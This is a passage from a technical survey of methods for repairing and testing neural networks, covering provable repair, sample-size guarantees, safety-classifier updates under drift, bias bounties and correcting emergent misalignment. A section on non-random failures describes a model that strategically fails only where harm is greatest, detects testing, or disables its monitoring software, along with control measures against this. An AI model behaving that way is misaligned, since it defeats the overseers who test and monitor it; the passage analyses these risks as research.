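On the digits, full fine-tuning with the second setting corrected many more new foggy images than Provable Repair and lost a similar amount of accuracy on clear ones. Provable Repair did better with only 10 lines. It also had no training settings to choose, whereas full fine-tuning with the first setting failed completely in the 50-line test. The proof covers every point on the 100 lines but not other foggy images, about a third of which were still misclassified after the better of the two repairs.

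The ACAS Xu repair started with a network that violated one of the ten properties. That property covers a five-dimensional set of inputs, but for a network of this size the network's linear pieces could be calculated only in two dimensions. The proof therefore covers ten flat slices through the set and leaves almost all of it unproved. The repaired network corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violating inputs and still got all 5,466 inputs right in a sample that the original had got right. Full fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations (5,250) but broke 650 correct answers. Cautious fine-tuning corrected all the violations when it updated either of the last two layers, and it broke less than 1% of the correct answers. But it still got at least ten of the sampled repair points wrong, so a proof would have failed.

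### If-then rules for a prosthetic ankle

Majd and colleagues repaired a network that uses readings from sensors on the leg to control the ankle angle of a lower-leg prosthesis. They tested three kinds of rule: a fixed range for the ankle angle, a limit on how fast it could change, and an if-then rule. The if-then rule required the ankle angle to be at most 1 degree or at least 3 degrees when the thigh angle was between −2 and −0.5 degrees.

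Their method, NNRepLayer, gives a solver the rule as a hard condition on 150 samples. The solver changes one layer to satisfy the condition while keeping the outputs as close as possible to the training targets. For fine-tuning and retraining, the team had to write an acceptable target for each violating sample by hand. They tested each method on 2,000 held-out samples and averaged the results over 50 runs:

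| Rule | NNRepLayer: violations corrected | Fine-tuning: violations corrected | Retraining: violations corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Rate limit | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| If-then | 93% | 72% | 76% |

The if-then rule may be harder to satisfy with ordinary training because the permitted angles are in two separate ranges. If one sample has a target of 1 degree and a very similar one has a target of 3, a network that averages them outputs 2, which the rule forbids. A solver can handle "at most 1 or at least 3" by selecting one of the two ranges.

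The proof covers only the samples given to the solver, so NNRepLayer could still miss 7% of the held-out violations. Majd and colleagues also describe a version with a verifier, which would prove the rule for the whole input set if the process stopped. They tested the fixed and rate limits on a person walking with the device, but the if-then rule only in simulation.

### BIRDNN's probabilistic guarantee

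Liang and colleagues replace the proof with sampling. They draw random inputs from the region where violations occur and find the share q that already satisfy the property. If the repair corrects a share u of the violating inputs and breaks a share v of the others, the share that satisfies the property afterwards is

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

With q = 90%, u = 95% and v = 1%, the formula gives 98.6%. Liang and colleagues call the guarantee "probably approximated correct". It concerns the expected share of acceptable inputs, so it is much weaker than a proof that the whole region is safe. If violations made up one millionth of the region, 10,000 random samples would miss them all 99% of the time.

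But sampling is much faster. On the ACAS Xu network that Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired, BIRDNN's retraining version took 87 seconds, while Veritex, which calculates the exact set of possible outputs, took 36 minutes. Both repaired networks passed every test sample. BIRDNN also works with networks whose units aren't piecewise linear, which Provable Repair can correct only at listed points.

### Why the proofs don't extend to "be helpful"

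Recent work has extended proofs to larger networks, but only for listed examples. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs one layer near the end of BERT and DistilBERT, two text classifiers much smaller than today's chatbots. The repair set contains sentences that attackers altered slightly to change their classification. A solver searches for a small weight change that corrects all of these sentences while preserving the classifications on a protected set. Because the solver uses a linear approximation of the network, the system repeats the calculation until the actual network classifies every repair sentence correctly.

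The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT on two tasks: judging whether a review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Version | Reviews: new attacks | Reviews: ordinary text | Sentence pairs: new attacks | Sentence pairs: ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.3% | 98.2% | 37.4% | 99.2% |
| LoRA on the same layer | 56.7% | 97.5% | 32.3% | 97.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 93.6% | 36.3% | 80.8% |
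| WARP | 69.0% | 91.4% | 44.1% | 83.8% |

WARP generalised best to new attacks and kept every verdict in the protected set, but accuracy on ordinary text outside that set fell by about 7 points for reviews and 15 for sentence pairs. The proof also guarantees that small changes to the numbers entering the repaired layer won't alter the verdict on a repaired example. However, replacing a single word could change those numbers by more than the guarantee allows.

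Hsu and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work. The repair method in *RepTran* offers no proof, but the paper still lists as an open question whether the search would finish in a practical time on models with billions of parameters. Exact methods reach their limits at much smaller sizes. Majd and colleagues repaired layers of up to 256 units, and the solver sometimes took ten hours. In 2020, Dong and colleagues thought verifiers might never handle some real-world networks.

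A faster verifier alone couldn't prove that a chatbot is helpful or doesn't flatter its users. The input set for "do not flatter" would have to include every message in which a user might want undeserved praise, and no list of numerical ranges can define that set. Listing the messages individually is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. The output set is just as hard to define, because "this is a strong start" may be fair about one essay and flattery about another. A developer could define flattery as whatever a second model flags, but that model's mistakes would carry over into the proof, and the verifier would have to analyse both models.

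Developers can still prove narrow requirements by checking every case. Suppose a message on the moderation platform contains five words that each have a standard and a dialect spelling. The developer could require the same verdict for all 32 combinations and run the classifier on each one. If the verdicts all match, the requirement holds for that message, but the next message needs its own check.

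## Testing a repaired model and the statistical guarantee this gives

When nobody can prove that a repair works, the developer has to test the model on a sample of cases. A good result supports a claim about untested cases only if the sample is random and large enough.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the repaired model still gets a share e of the failure region wrong. A random case from the region then passes with probability 1 − e, and n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, 100 cases all pass 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 cases is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%. With 299 cases, the probability falls just below 5%. If all n cases pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below e once

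(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

For small e, n is about 3/e. The last column of the table applies to the moderation platform, where 2% of messages are in the dialect.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases that must all pass | Random messages that contain this many in the dialect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

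The 95% is the probability that a bad repair fails the test, not the probability that a repair that passes is good. Suppose a developer tests 100 repairs, of which 10 are perfect and 90 leave an error rate of 1%. All 10 perfect repairs pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the repairs that pass are bad.

The test is also strict, since a repair with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. The developer can allow some errors by testing more cases. With the same 1% limit, allowing one error takes 473 cases. On the moderation platform, the limit for the dialect was 10%, so the classifier can make up to 21 errors on the 300 held-out messages and still pass. A classifier with an error rate of 10% would make 21 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

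The calculation assumes independent cases and correct labels. Three hundred messages from ten users provide less evidence than 300 messages from 300 users. If 2% of the gold-standard labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear to fail about six of 299 cases. The result also applies only to the dialect messages that were identified. If software finds only 80% of them, the classifier could be wrong on all the rest.

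The developer needs a separate test of the behaviour the repair should preserve, but this may take few labels. An update can cause new errors only where the old and new versions give different verdicts. If they agree on 2,995 randomly chosen messages outside the dialect, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 0.1% of such messages. If so, the error rate there has risen by less than the permitted 0.1 percentage points, whatever the correct verdicts are. If the versions disagree on some of the messages, annotators need to label only those.

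### Cases chosen because they were hard

An acquisition rule may leave a developer with hundreds of labelled hard cases and the wish to test on them. Suppose 10% of dialect messages contain the insult that is friendly in the dialect. The repaired classifier gets 20% of these wrong and 0.5% of the others, so its error rate in the dialect is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 2.45%. If the acquisition rule fills half of a 300-message test with friendly insults, the developer should expect an error rate of 10.25%, or about 31 errors.

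Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each result by its type's share of dialect messages divided by that type's share of the test. Friendly insults make up 10% of dialect messages but 50% of the test, so each one counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. Each of the other messages counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. With 30 errors on friendly insults and an average of 0.75 errors on the others, the estimated error rate on dialect messages is (30 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.8)/300 = 2.45%.

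To reweight the test results, the developer has to know how likely the rule was to select each case, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being selected. If the rule selects only messages that the model scores near 0.5, reweighting can't account for the model's confident mistakes, because the test doesn't include them. Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because one error among the other messages counts as much as nine among the friendly insults.

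Hard cases can also make a repair look better than it is. If the old classifier got all of them wrong, they can't reveal new errors on messages it used to get right.

### Testing again after a failed repair

Each further attempt gives a bad repair another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a developer tries five repairs that all leave an error rate of 1%, and tests each on 299 fresh cases. The chance that at least one passes is about 22%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer can limit the chance of a bad repair passing to 1% per attempt. This requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, or 459 cases per attempt, which means collecting about 22,950 random messages on the platform.

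A developer who doesn't know how many attempts they will need can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving the allowance each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs 368 test cases and the fifth needs 643.

If the developer sees which cases failed and trains on them, those cases are no longer a fair test, so the next attempt needs new ones. But if a separate team keeps the cases secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", the same 459 can serve for all five attempts. Until a repair passes, every report is "fail", so the developer would try the same repairs whichever cases were in the test.

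The same problem arises when a developer tests several versions and keeps the best. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that anyone who uses a test to choose or change a model needs either a fresh test or a calculation that accounts for the choice.

### Repairing a safety classifier as its traffic changes

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, simulated a deployment that needs repeated repairs. They used Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier that judges whether a user's prompt and a chatbot's response are safe. They left the classifier unchanged and added two probes, small classifiers that use its internal numbers to estimate whether its verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts and the other "unsafe" ones. The system reverses a verdict when the probe estimates that it is more likely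 wrong than right.

To simulate changing traffic, they added examples from a category of harm that the probes hadn't trained on, such as disinformation or fraud, and gradually raised its share towards 30%. They used ten categories and ran each one ten times with different random draws, which gave 100 episodes. The repair process has four steps:

1. A monitor tracks the probes' estimates and raises an alarm when likely errors become more common. This takes no labels.
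2. A language model applies the written policy to label 300 items from the current mix of traffic, and the system refits the probes.
3. The system tests the result on a separate block of 300 labelled items. The update passes if the share of unsafe items it catches is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the traffic changed, and the share of safe items it blocks is at most 5 points higher.
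4. If the update fails, the system adds 300 more labels and tries again, up to four attempts in total. After that, the operator has to fine-tune the classifier itself.

In a separate test, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs with a new category. In the median run, the category made up 11.5% of traffic when the monitor raised the alarm. The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs where the traffic hadn't changed.

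The process repaired 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels per episode. Without the cap on labels, it repaired 87. But "repaired" means only that performance stayed within the 5-point limits. In 35 of the 79 episodes, the updated probes caught no more of the unsafe items in the test block than the old probes did.

A block of 300 items is also too small to apply these limits reliably. In one block, only 47 items were unsafe, and an update had to catch at least 36 of them to pass. A system that catches 70% of unsafe items in the long run, six points below the limit, would still reach 36 about one time in five. The process also reused the same block for every attempt in an episode without tightening the limits.

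Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier in only one episode, which involved disinformation and in which thirteen probe updates had failed even after using all 3,720 available labels. They trained the classifier on 480 of those labels, repeated this with five random seeds, and tested the resulting versions on a new block of 300 items and a larger set of 2,820. To pass, a version had to catch at least 76.05% of unsafe items and block at most 6.92% of safe ones.

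| Version | Unsafe items caught, larger set | Safe items blocked, larger set | Passes on the larger set? | Passes on the 300-item block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.7% | Yes | No |
| Original classifier with refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Yes | No |
| Plain fine-tune | 80.3% to 85.2% | 6.5% to 8.5% | 1 of 5 seeds | 4 of 5 seeds |
| Fine-tune with refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | 5 of 5 seeds | 4 of 5 seeds |

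On the larger set, the plain fine-tune caught more unsafe items but exceeded the over-blocking limit in four of five seeds. Yet four of the five plain fine-tunes passed on the small block. The original classifier with refitted probes failed on the small block but passed on the larger set, so Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that this episode doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary. A single episode also can't show how often plain fine-tuning causes over-blocking.

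They also ran five deployments through several new categories in a row, and one deployment had four successful repairs. Each repair's test result became the standard for the next, so losses of up to 5 points per repair could add up unnoticed.

### Bias bounties

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a similar scheme for models that perform badly on some groups. A participant submits a rule that determines which inputs belong to a group, and a model that does better than the existing one on that group. The developer can use the rule to test the claim on new cases, so a participant can't succeed with a list of cherry-picked mistakes. Requiring a better model excludes groups where no improvement is possible, such as images too blurry to recognise.

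For each submission, the algorithm does the following:

1. On held-out data, it measures the group's share of all cases, μ, and how much the submitted model reduces the average loss within the group, Δ. It accepts the submission if μΔ is at least 3ε/4, where the developer chooses ε. A smaller ε lets smaller improvements through.
2. If it accepts, the combined model uses the submitted model for inputs in the group and the previous version for all others.
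3. It then checks whether any earlier version did better on a group it had already accepted. If the difference is large enough to pass the same test, it adds a rule that sends that group back to the earlier version, and it repeats the check.

Suppose someone submits a model that cuts the dialect error rate from 40% to 10%. The dialect makes up 2% of messages, so μΔ = 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The overall error rate falls by the same amount, from 3.74% to 3.14%. The submission passes if ε is at most 0.008.

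With enough held-out data, each accepted change lowers the overall loss by at least ε/2. The loss can't go below zero, so the process must eventually stop. Starting from an error rate of 3.74% with ε = 0.008, the algorithm can make at most nine changes, including those in step 3. When it stops, either the model is close to the best possible or nobody has found a large enough improvement.

Step 3 is needed because groups overlap. A later participant might submit a model that does better on short messages overall but worse on short messages in the dialect. With this step, the combined model's loss on an accepted group stays, with high probability, within ε/μ of the lowest loss that any earlier version achieved on that group. This margin is very wide for small groups. For the dialect, it is 0.008/0.02, or 40 percentage points, so the guarantee would still hold if the error rate rose from 10%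 to 50%. To limit the rise to one percentage point, the developer would need ε = 0.0002.

Groups that nobody has submitted have no such protection. In an experiment predicting income from census data for Oregon, adding models for young and middle-aged people noticeably raised the error for Native American and Pacific Islander residents, a group the algorithm hadn't yet processed. The order of submissions also affected the error for individual groups. In a test predicting employment in New York, two orders gave almost the same overall error, but the final error for Black residents differed by 6.5 points.

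The held-out set can serve for many submissions because participants learn only whether each one passed, and only a few can pass. They therefore learn little about the particular cases in it. The proven requirement is

65 ln(2U/δ)/ε³

labelled cases, where U is the number of submissions and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling U from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the requirement by only about 7%. But with U = 1,000, δ = 5% and ε = 0.008, it is already about 1.3 billion cases. This is a worst-case bound and a developer could probably manage with far fewer, but then the proof wouldn't apply.

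The proof also assumes that the held-out cases are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct bias from collecting the wrong data, for example when the sample leaves out typical members of a group. Wrong labels would also make the check unreliable.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone. One of the most successful teams had 15 submissions accepted and cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Two of these submissions, separate models for men and women, accounted for all but 0.3 points of the reduction. Students saw the held-out error after every submission, whether it passed or not, so some of the small gains from the other 13 may have come from fitting the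 held-out set.

### Inputs that change after the test

A test result applies only to the mix of inputs from which the developer drew the test cases. In the example with friendly insults, the classifier's error rate was 2.45% when 10% of dialect messages contained the insult. If that share later rose to 50%, the same classifier's error rate would be 10.25%. Users who want to evade moderation can cause such a shift by finding a threat that the classifier allows and sending it repeatedly.

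Regular random checks can detect these changes, but each check needs new labels. The monitor in Sandoval and Topcu's system doesn't need them, but it can miss a change. Two of their five long-running deployments ended with a new category that didn't set off an alarm. Since the system collects labels only after an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu couldn't confirm that these missed changes were harmless.

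*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists keeping a model's error rate at its tested level after deployment as an open problem. One approach is to keep training the model on the inputs it receives in use, but the available guarantees cover only average performance, so the model could still make a single serious error.

### Requirements nobody tested

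A test of one requirement provides no evidence about others, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the sampling argument from cases to requirements. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of guarantees such as "with 95% confidence, the error rate is below 1%". They define a requirement as a way to score errors, a distribution of inputs and a limit on the average score. A self-driving car might have one requirement for staying close to human driving on ordinary roads and another for avoiding rare hazards. Even very good results on ordinary roads then can't make up for failing the hazard requirement.

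The developer draws requirements at random from a larger population, tests the model on a few random cases for each, and accepts it only if its measured error rate is within the limit for every requirement tested. If the model's true error rate on a requirement exceeds the limit by more than a margin γ, (ln 2)/(2γ²) cases for that requirement are enough to detect this at least half the time. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 35 cases.

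Suppose the model violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 10 points. Testing a randomly drawn requirement then has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing a violation, so the chance that the model passes 120 of them is below 5%. If the model does pass them all, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it violates at most 5% of requirements by more than 10 points. At 35 test cases per requirement, this takes 4,200 test cases.

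That remaining 5% could include the requirement that matters most. The claim also depends on drawing the requirements from a suitable population. If 120 requirements all concern the same friendly insult, passing them doesn't show how the model handles threats. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it tests. They also don't settle when a model that meets its training requirements will meet unseen ones.

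### Failures that aren't random

An error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. A coding agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks might make ordinary mistakes, but it would be much more dangerous if the tasks it failed were the ones where it could disable the software that monitors it.

Standard learning theory treats a model's remaining failures as randomly distributed among the inputs. UK AISI's alignment research agenda describes the worst case for advanced AI systems as a model that can strategically control when it fails. Such a model could behave well on almost every input and fail only on the few where failure would do the most damage.

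Random testing would rarely expose a very rare failure. A model that fails on only one input in 100,000 has a 99.7% chance of passing 299 random tests. If the model can also detect when it is being tested, it could behave differently in real use, so passing any number of tests would not be evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

More test cases can't solve this second problem, so part of the work is to limit the harm from the remaining failures. UK AISI's open problems include restricting what a system can do in those cases and checking an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. The agenda also suggests combining many outputs so that no single response determines what happens. For example, requiring someone to approve any change to the monitoring software wouldn't change the coding agent's error rate, but it would prevent the agent from disabling the monitor on its own.

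## How targeted data compare with the same amount of ordinary training data

A repaired model usually does better than the original on the held-out failures, but some of that improvement may not come from how the developer chose the data. In Data-Centric Debugging, for example, training on randomly chosen images produced about two thirds of the improvement. To measure the effect of choosing the data, the developer needs a second updated model that differs only in how its data were chosen.

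### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both versions should start from the same model and go through the same training procedure, including the step size and the rule for stopping. A developer who tunes these settings only for the favoured version can create a difference that the data didn't cause. Sotoudeh and Thakur's fine-tuned digit classifier, for instance, lost far more accuracy with one group of settings than with another.

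The amount of data should also be equal, but there are several ways to count it. A thousand long answers give the model more tokens to learn from than a thousand short ones, even though the number of examples is the same.

Comparing equal numbers of labels shows whether targeted examples are more useful, but judging whether targeting is worth paying for requires comparing equal spending. Suppose the moderation platform pays $4 to label a dialect message and $1 for any other, and has spent $2,000 finding the failure region. A repair set of 700 dialect messages then costs $4,800 in total. Seven hundred random messages would include only about 14 in the dialect, but $4,800 would pay to label about 4,500 random messages, including about 90 in the dialect. The other 4,400 labels might improve the classifier on messages outside the dialect.

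Different controls also rule out different explanations for an improvement:

| Control, with the same number of examples | Explanation it rules out if the repair does better |
|---|---|
| General or randomly drawn examples | Any further training would have helped as much |
| Correct examples from the same subject, but about other cases | More practice in the subject would have helped as much |
| The failing cases with their wrong answers reworded | New text about these cases would have helped as much, whatever its content |

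Chance differences between training runs can hide a small effect or create a false one. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is one point, a developer needs about 17 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Detecting a difference of two points takes about six runs of each. Most published comparisons of language models use three runs or fewer.

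### Correcting a model trained on bad medical advice

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) used matched controls to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to prevent with early stopping. Epifano trained the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 medical questions answered with bad advice, mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. The training changed only a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single layer, and Epifano repeated it with three random seeds.

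Each resulting model answered 56 open questions 20 times. Another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The share of misaligned answers was 28.5% for the resulting models and 0.6% for the original model.

Epifano then gave each misaligned model 107 further training steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first set contained questions from the harmful data with corrected answers written by a language model. The second contained newly written medical questions with correct answers. The third, the control, contained ordinary chat, with answers chosen to match the lengths of the corrected answers in the first set. Epifano cites a 2026 study in which Rao and colleagues found that apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they matched response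 lengths.

The two datasets were only roughly matched in size, with about 130,000 tokens in the chat answers and 116,000 in the corrections. The chat prompts were also much longer, so training on the chat data processed about three times as many tokens overall, although the prompts didn't count toward the loss.

The table shows the results. The quality scores come from a judge model's ratings of answers to 200 held-out medical questions. The approximate scores are calculated from the differences that Epifano reports.

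| Version | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% | 85.5 |
| After training on bad advice | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Repaired with ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Repaired with correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Repaired with corrections of the harmful examples | 2.4% | about 75 |

Training on ordinary chat reduced misalignment by 13.6 points, about half of the 26.1-point reduction from training on the corrections. The corrections therefore had an advantage of 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). Without the ordinary chat control, a developer would have attributed the full 26.1 points to the choice of data, about twice its real effect.

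This difference may be because the misaligned model had less to learn from the chat examples than from the corrections. The chat examples came from the same dataset as the harmless half of its original training data, and it already predicted them well. Its loss on them started at 0.63 and barely fell, while its loss on the corrections started at 1.49. Epifano infers that the useful training signal comes from places where the model is wrong.

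None of the repairs fully restored the original medical ability. Standard multiple-choice tests would not have revealed this kind of damage. In a check on 17 models trained on versions of the harmful mixture, average scores on groups of such tests stayed within one point of the original model's, but the judged quality of the models' medical answers was more than 35 points lower.

### How narrow the target has to be

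Correct answers to other medical questions reduced misalignment as much as corrections of the harmful examples did. The difference was 0.1 points, well inside the 4.5-point margin Epifano had set in advance for treating two results as equivalent. The corrections had a small advantage, 0.6 points, in the scores from one of the three judge models.

The new medical questions were still targeted data, because the model had learned to give bad medical advice in general and so failed on them too. The result suggests that developers can target a failure without having the particular training examples that caused it.

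In a separate experiment that showed a wider range of targets, Epifano changed the harmful training set before any training. Each version in the table treats the same randomly chosen quarter of the bad-advice examples in a different way.

| Treatment of a quarter of the bad advice | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|
| No change | 28.5% |
| Delete | 26.8% |
| Delete, then add people's answers to unrelated questions | 26.3% |
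| Delete, then add correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| Delete, then add a language model's answers to unrelated questions | 21.8% |
| Correct | 19.5% |

The unrelated questions concerned home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Answers written by a language model reduced misalignment, but human-written answers to the same questions barely reduced it. The way an answer is written may therefore matter as much as its topic. But such model-written answers didn't repair the medical advice. When Epifano added a similar set without deleting anything, misalignment fell to 22.7%, while medical quality didn't measurably improve. Correcting a quarter of the bad medical advice raised medical quality by 17 points.

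Rewording bad answers without correcting them didn't help. The rate was 29.6% after Epifano reworded a tenth of them, compared with 24.8% after correcting the same tenth. With three runs of each version, several of the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, corrections did better than answers to other medical questions by 3.7 points in the first three runs. In three more runs, the gap was 6.6 points but varied too much to be statistically significant.

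Epifano also tested whether searching for the most harmful examples was worth the effort. One method used gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to the misaligned answers. Its estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.87 for the groups of examples used to develop it, but at −0.05 for new groups. Scoring every example with this and similar methods took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

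Asking a language model to rate how harmful each training answer was cost a few dollars and worked better than the expensive gradient method. Correcting the 685 examples it rated most harmful left 22.3% of the repaired model's answers misaligned. Correcting the gradient method's choices left 25.1% misaligned, which was no better than the 24.8% left by correcting bad-advice examples chosen at random.

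These results concern a very small adapter and one kind of fault, although correction also worked better than deletion with a second model and with bad financial advice. The 56 questions may also fail to detect some remaining misalignment. Epifano notes that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) removed misalignment on these questions by training on harmless data, but could still trigger it with prompts that resembled the harmful training data. Epifano didn't test the repaired models with such prompts.

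Some failures need training data that addresses them more specifically. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy test, 50 good answers about users' privacy produced an improvement that thousands of general safety examples did not.

### Retrieving pretraining text with phrases from failed attempts

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, used a model's failures to choose data for an earlier stage of training. They studied reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at each question, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If the model almost always fails after reaching a certain point in its reasoning, it produces few successes there to learn from. Their method has four steps:

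1. Run reinforcement learning as usual and collect the model's attempts.
2. Find phrases of three to six tokens that occur often enough to measure, and rank them by how rarely the attempts containing them succeed.
3. Search a pretraining corpus for exact matches to the worst phrases, and take about 2,000 tokens of text around each match, up to 35 million tokens in total.
4. Return to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, continue pretraining it on this text, and run the same reinforcement learning again.

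When OLMo2-1B, a small open model, used phrases such as "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake" in its attempts at school mathematics problems, only about 6% of those attempts succeeded. With a larger set of 66 phrases, 24% of the attempts containing at least one succeeded, compared with 44% of the others. The phrases don't necessarily cause the failures, since a model may write "Let's recheck" because its attempt has already gone wrong. For 46% of the affected questions, another of the model's five attempts was correct.

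The control used the same search and number of tokens, but with neutral phrases such as "first" and "step 1". In the table, "mixture" is the average score on tests of mathematics, social common sense, general knowledge and trivia, and "reasoning" is the average score on eight mathematics and science tests. All scores were measured after reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on higher-quality text.

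| Model and task | No extra pretraining | Control text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B before mid-training, school mathematics | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-1B before mid-training, mixture | 43.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% |
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| OLMo2-1B, mixture | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 74.5% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mixture | 52.4% | 52.2% | 52.8% |
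| Qwen3-1.7B, mixture | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 31.7% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 91.9% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixture | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 44.0% | 43.9% | 44.7% |

Targeted text beat the control in 10 of the 11 settings, by 1.1 points on average, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and most rows come from a single run. Even the two-point gain in the first row, which averages three runs, is uncertain, because the control scored higher in one of the three pairs of runs.

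The control did worse than no extra pretraining in seven settings, so part of the targeted text's advantage over the control reflects harm from the control text. The first column shows that targeted text gained an average of 0.9 points over no extra pretraining, which is also relevant to a developer deciding whether to do anything at all.

In five of the settings, the phrases came from a different model's failures. Targeted text beat the control by an average of 1.5 points in those five, compared with 0.8 in the other six. These results are too few and too noisy to show that another model's failures are a better guide, but they don't suggest that the text has to match the model's own weaknesses.

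Ready-made data worked just as well as targeted data in the one case where Wang and Chen tried it. On school mathematics, 35 million tokens from a curated collection of mathematical web pages brought OLMo2-1B to 60.7%, compared with 60.6% for the targeted text. They acknowledge that such a collection is the cheaper choice when one exists.

### What happened with more text

Wang and Chen also gave OLMo2-1B a billion tokens of extra pretraining, testing seven shares of targeted text from none to all. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was between 51.4% and 52.1%, with no steady trend across the shares, compared with 52.6% without any extra pretraining. Two runs with the same share could differ by more than the 0.7-point spread between shares, so the share of targeted text made no detectable difference at this size.

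A large amount of targeted text could also do more harm than random text. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score on the eight reasoning tests after the extra pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

| Extra pretraining | Targeted text | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 35 million tokens | 40.5% | 33.4% |
| 1 billion tokens | 18.8% | 28.5% |

With the smaller amount, the targeted text was seven points better than random text, but with thirty times as much, it was almost ten points worse. A developer therefore can't assume that enlarging a helpful repair set will make it help more. Mixing 35 million targeted tokens with 965 million random ones gave 27.4%, so diluting the targeted text didn't preserve its benefit.

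Evidence is mixed on whether the method repaired the failures it had found. On school mathematics, where Wang and Chen added the text before mid-training, OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" in 2,166 attempts instead of 591, but still succeeded in only 6% of them. Across the 66 phrases, attempts that contained one succeeded 29.2% of the time after targeted pretraining and 28.7% after control pretraining, so the model's checking was hardly more effective, though it checked more often.

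Success rates rose much more for attempts containing some phrases about specific operations. Qwen3-4B had never succeeded in an attempt containing "the inverse of A", and afterwards it succeeded in about half of them. But when Wang and Chen used text retrieved for Qwen3-4B's own failures, the average success rate over ten such phrases fell from 17.8% to 16.9%.

The comparison holds the number of tokens fixed but not the compute used to find the failures, because the phrases come from a complete run of reinforcement learning. A developer who has already done that run and is unhappy with the result needs no extra compute for this step. Otherwise, the method roughly doubles the compute needed for the reinforcement learning stage.

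### How retraining and fine-tuning compare with smaller changes

Whether a repair succeeds also depends on how the developer updates the model. In a study of 16 repair methods for image classifiers, You and colleagues found that whole-model methods corrected the most errors and single-layer methods caused the fewest new ones. Methods that change selected neurons came between the two on both measures, correcting 7.3% of errors and causing new errors on 1.72% of test cases. But they reduced overall accuracy the most, by an average of 1.0% in relative terms, compared with a 0.5% fall for single-layer methods and a 0.2% rise for whole-model methods.

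Among the whole-model methods, those that retrained the model generally corrected more errors than those that fine-tuned it, but also introduced more new ones. Apricot trains 20 more versions of the model, each on part of the original data. It then moves the faulty model's weights towards the versions that handle the failing cases correctly and away from the versions that don't. It caused new errors on 2.25% of test cases on average. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes on images altered to look like the failures, caused new errors on 0.48%.

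HUDD comes closest to collecting targeted new data. It groups the failures, picks typical ones from each group, and retrains the model on new images that resemble them. It ranked among the top three methods for accuracy on four of the five datasets, but it also made the models easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image.

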